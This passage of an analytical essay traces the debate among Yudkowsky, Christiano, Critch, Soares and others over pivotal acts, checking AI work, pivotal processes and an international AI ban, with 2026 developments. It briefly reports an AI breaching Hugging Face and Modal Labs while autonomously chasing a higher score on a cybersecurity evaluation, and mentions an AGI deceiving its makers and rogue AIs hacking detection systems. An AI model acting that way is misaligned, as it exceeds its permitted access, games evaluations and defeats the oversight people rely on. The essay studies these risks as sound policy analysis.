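Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's list. He thinks that AI could disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, that getting everyone not to build it is a very hard policy problem, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He argues that aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Together these could greatly reduce the risk, even if none would be enough alone.

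Christiano's reply to step 2 depends on what AIs can do before they are dangerous. He expects them to contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems and proposing fixes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, since AIs may also fail to solve what people can't. He also doubts that an AI good enough for pivotal research must already be a master manipulator, because developers will train AIs mainly for research and give them tools for it. Superhuman research ability could well come before superhuman manipulation.

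Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's point about practice (step 7) misses how early AIs will do large projects. He expects them to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in big collaborations that include many humans at first. A commenter on the essay instead read Yudkowsky as posing a dilemma, in which an AI trained on weak tasks either is too weak to build nanotechnology or has learned general intelligence along the way and will kill you when you set it to work. On that reading, Christiano's answer works only if combining the skills doesn't require dangerous general intelligence.

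Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most directly about whether humans can check an AGI's work. Yudkowsky says that no output of an AGI is both pivotal and something humans can check. Christiano replies that in almost every field, verifying work is much easier than producing it. They can both be right about different outputs. Elsewhere in his list, Yudkowsky gives the example that people in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. But they could build one and feel the air. Researchers can often test a proposed alignment method on weaker systems in the same way, though success there may not carry over to stronger ones. Nobody can test a plan to melt every GPU in the world before carrying it out. Christiano's point is therefore much stronger for a long series of research results than for one irreversible act.

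### Evidence from 2026

Both sides expected AI to master mathematics before nanotechnology. In the later dialogue, Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics in a shallow way, as it had played the board game Go. Yudkowsky had the same sense, though he thought mathematics might be less shallow than Go. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude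 with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof supports step 4 in mathematics, because AI helped find something that people had sought for 167 years. It also fits Ngo's view that an AI can be extraordinarily good at mathematics without trying to take over the world. But Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and holds conversations, not the narrow theorem-prover that Yudkowsky thought might be safe. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone can build an AI with this mathematical ability but without the general abilities.

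When it comes to checking, the proof is an exception to the pattern Yudkowsky describes. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People can still know that the theorem is true without following the argument, because mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly. Nobody can yet write "this plan leaves everyone alive" in Lean, so step 6 still stands for plans in the physical world. The proof also doesn't stop anyone from building an AGI, which is consistent with Arbital listing it as a non-pivotal achievement.

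The way Alpöge and Claude divided the work fits Christiano's expectation that AI would help researchers by suggesting ideas before it became catastrophic. But alignment research has no equivalent of Lean to sort good suggestions from bad. Success in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that AI can speed up alignment research enough to keep pace with more powerful models.

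## Whether one group should plan to act alone

Even if somebody could build an AI strong enough for a pivotal act and safe enough to trust with one, a person or group would still have to give the order, and most of the acts in this debate would interfere with people who never agreed to them. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that no AI company should plan to carry out a pivotal act. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that one should, and others whose jokes about it left their real view unclear.

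### The argument Critch attacks

Critch reconstructs their reasoning in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

He accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects carry on, since the first group isn't the only one that could stop them. He rejects the third because a group with an AGI doesn't have to use it to shut the others down. Long before then, its AIs will probably do other things that surprise people. The group can show these to influential outsiders who didn't think them possible, and the outsiders can help regulate everyone.

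One reader thought Critch had conceded too much in step 2, because a safe AGI might protect people while other projects continued. It might, for example, supply vaccines against new viruses, deter attackers, or help rivals reach agreements. But the reader later noticed that safety takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

Critch's objection applies to acts that shut down other projects by force, even if nobody gets hurt. His examples include hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to break their chips, and flooding the media with campaigns against them. The objection doesn't obviously apply to uploading fifty researchers to work on alignment. But it might apply to a version Rob Bensinger suggested, in which thousands of fast-thinking uploads would monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

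### The harm from having the plan

Critch thinks a company would do damage just by intending to shut down other AI companies, years before it had an AGI to do it with. It would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and they would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the company grew, employees would start to distrust each other, because any new colleague with ordinary opinions might turn against the plan. The chief executive would also have reason to worry that someone willing to break into other companies for the greater good might leave with the AI on a thumb drive.

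Rivals would hear about the plan, if only because staff move between companies. They would fear losing any say over the future and might also fear for their physical safety. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them and might do something rash.

These are predictions, and Critch offers no case in which they came true. He also reports that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to hold this philosophy, so there was no obvious company to test the predictions on. The point about racing seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the character of the staff. Any rival that believes in the plan has a reason to hurry. It's hard to say how much this would add to the racing that commercial competition already causes.

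Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. People could use them if an AGI escaped onto the internet or a country was building one recklessly, and they would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build them. If a company has its AGI carry out or even design an attack on hardware, there is also a danger that the AGI is deceiving its makers.

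### From a pivotal act to a pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak, safe AI could carry out a pivotal act, but concluded that if any sufficient act is dangerous, no single actor should attempt one. Humanity may still need to change course just as sharply, but many institutions could each do a part, in what he calls a pivotal process.

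Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AIs. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch admits that the example needs many more details before it would make anyone safe, and that the institutions might fail to coordinate. He still thinks a process is safer, because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because it doesn't keep alarming everyone else.

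Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's example sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because Critch had left the enforcement vague. He asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" that monitors every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

A commenter with knowledge of computer security said that non-nuclear pulse weapons probably still rely on chemical explosives, so the network might amount to missiles that launch when software flags a suspected rogue AI. The software could be wrong, or the suspect computer could be in China or Russia. Another commenter argued that any system able to recognize rogue AIs would have to be complex and frequently updated, so a rogue AI could probably hack it.

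These replies are stronger objections to the immune system than to the idea of a pivotal process. Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would work, and worldwide monitoring is no less frightening when one company does it. But Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work doesn't settle what happens to a country that refuses to take part.

Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but didn't want people to shun pivotal acts. He thought a plan with many steps and actors would be harder to check for flaws, and that committees might slow down the most careful project until a careless one overtook it. He also distinguished between a choice that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, for example, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing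 caused much more harm. In his view, even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to feel free to plan for one.

Another commenter repeated the complaint that the concept of a pivotal act encourages people to look for heroic deeds. The definition excludes, for instance, a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. This commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger put the chance for pivotal processes at the same 2–5%, and proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously. That seems sensible, since the two sides are far apart and neither can show its estimate is right.

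Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can persuade governments. In a comment on Critch's April post, one critic wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The critic argued that people favor pivotal acts because they are much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake. Another commenter described a trade-off in which a group with more political ability needs less technical ability, and vice versa. Critch liked this framing, which describes the question better than a choice between a lone company and the United Nations does.

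### Who would give the order

In the comments on his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he didn't see how any lab or government would realistically come to carry out a pivotal act, even if someone had solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of the big labs, or their governments, to knowingly go along with one. The least implausible story he could offer was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would form a walled-off team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He thought this political problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it.

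The person questioning him expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate the AGI and use it for something else. Singapore might not protect the team much, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and Singapore would be under enormous diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy other people's property. One reply was that a country is a less attractive target if its ally can find and melt any object it likes. But that only works if the team has become a world power, which many people object to.

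This makes the constant temptation of having an obedient AI more serious. Arbital contrasts a Task AGI with a Sovereign, which mainly tempts its makers during development, when they may not yet have any special power over other people. Preventing dangerous AI with a Task AGI could take a long time, and its users would face the temptation throughout. One commenter imagined users asking for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible, and they would keep that ability after giving the order.

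Nate Soares took up this worry in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (October 2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is there when AGI arrives. In his view, those people should end the immediate danger but not decide how the future goes, leaving that to some process that allows for moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place forever. He also thinks nobody has to hurry to settle these larger questions once no AGI is about to destroy the world.

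A commenter objected that no such process is neutral, because any way of working out what people value will favor some values over others. A defender of the essay replied that Soares was asking only that the people in control of the AGI not favor their own present values over everyone else's, and that they could do that even if no process is perfectly neutral.

Theft is a harder problem for Soares. He trusts the people in control partly because he thinks solving alignment takes unusual competence and sanity, and he expects people with those qualities to be more willing to give up power. He also says that, as far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers want to avoid imposing their own values. These reasons don't apply to a government that confiscates a finished Task AGI, because it wouldn't have had to solve alignment, and the AGI might obey it just as well.

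### A halt enforced by governments

Yudkowsky and Soares now argue for an international ban instead. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. According to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down.

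*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some well-known models of 2025 exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

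The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years and would not need approval. Eventually, ordinary home computers could become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

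The draft treaty comes close to the one exception Yudkowsky allowed to point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, which says that holding back only delays the deadline. That exception is a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The treaty would stop the relevant software research, but it would track chips instead of halting their production. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with chips could break the agreement and move quickly, whereas a country that had to rebuild the industry might need a decade or more. They allowed chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and to balance safety against what is politically possible.

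The treaty would also be a delay, as its supporters acknowledge, and they hope it would allow decades to solve alignment. So the treaty is consistent with point 4, but Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed a great deal. In 2022 he mentioned a worldwide halt in one clause of an argument for pivotal acts, and now it is the main proposal. The treaty is also much closer to Critch's pivotal process, because many states would act together without an AGI. The draft aims to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, which would rule out most versions of the Task AGI until governments lifted the restrictions.

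Yudkowsky had criticized Critch for leaving enforcement vague. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, he and Soares say explicitly that the signatories might have to use military force against a country that defied the ban. They expect this to be rare because leaders who understand the danger won't want to die either. But they admit that a country might take the risk if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The draft treaty, by contrast, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments. That may be reason enough to sign a treaty, but 10% is uncomfortably close to the 5% risk that Yudkowsky and Soares think some leaders might accept.

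Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Did evidence persuade outsiders?

Events in 2026 partly tested Critch's prediction that evidence would win over people outside the labs. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a security breach at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that provide services to AI developers. The breach happened while an AI was autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced his company to pause its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace their work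 to give society time to adapt. The breach is the sort of evidence Critch had in mind, but it was not staged, and Altman is not outside the labs.

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

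Some politicians responded. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on the leading labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with independent checks. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Both fit Critch's prediction better than the employees' letter does, but neither is binding.

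The most detailed plan came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In June, he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing for the worst risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he wanted more, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of this rule internally, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

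A 90-day wait wouldn't end the acute risk period, and on its own it isn't pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense. It could be part of a pivotal process if other countries adopted something similar. If they didn't, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

Amodei is asking for regulation, but he has also met the distrust that Critch expected a company to create by planning a pivotal act. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's first essay in September, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He added that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but also criticized Trump for saying that no regulation was necessary. Critch may therefore have underestimated how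 suspicious outsiders would be of a lab that brings them evidence, since the lab often stands to gain from the rules it recommends.

So far, US law does little to slow anyone down. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes several state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, and says that transparency is no longer enough. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's November plan had a "chilly reception" outside his company. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, sees an appetite for strict AI rules among the new members, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation.
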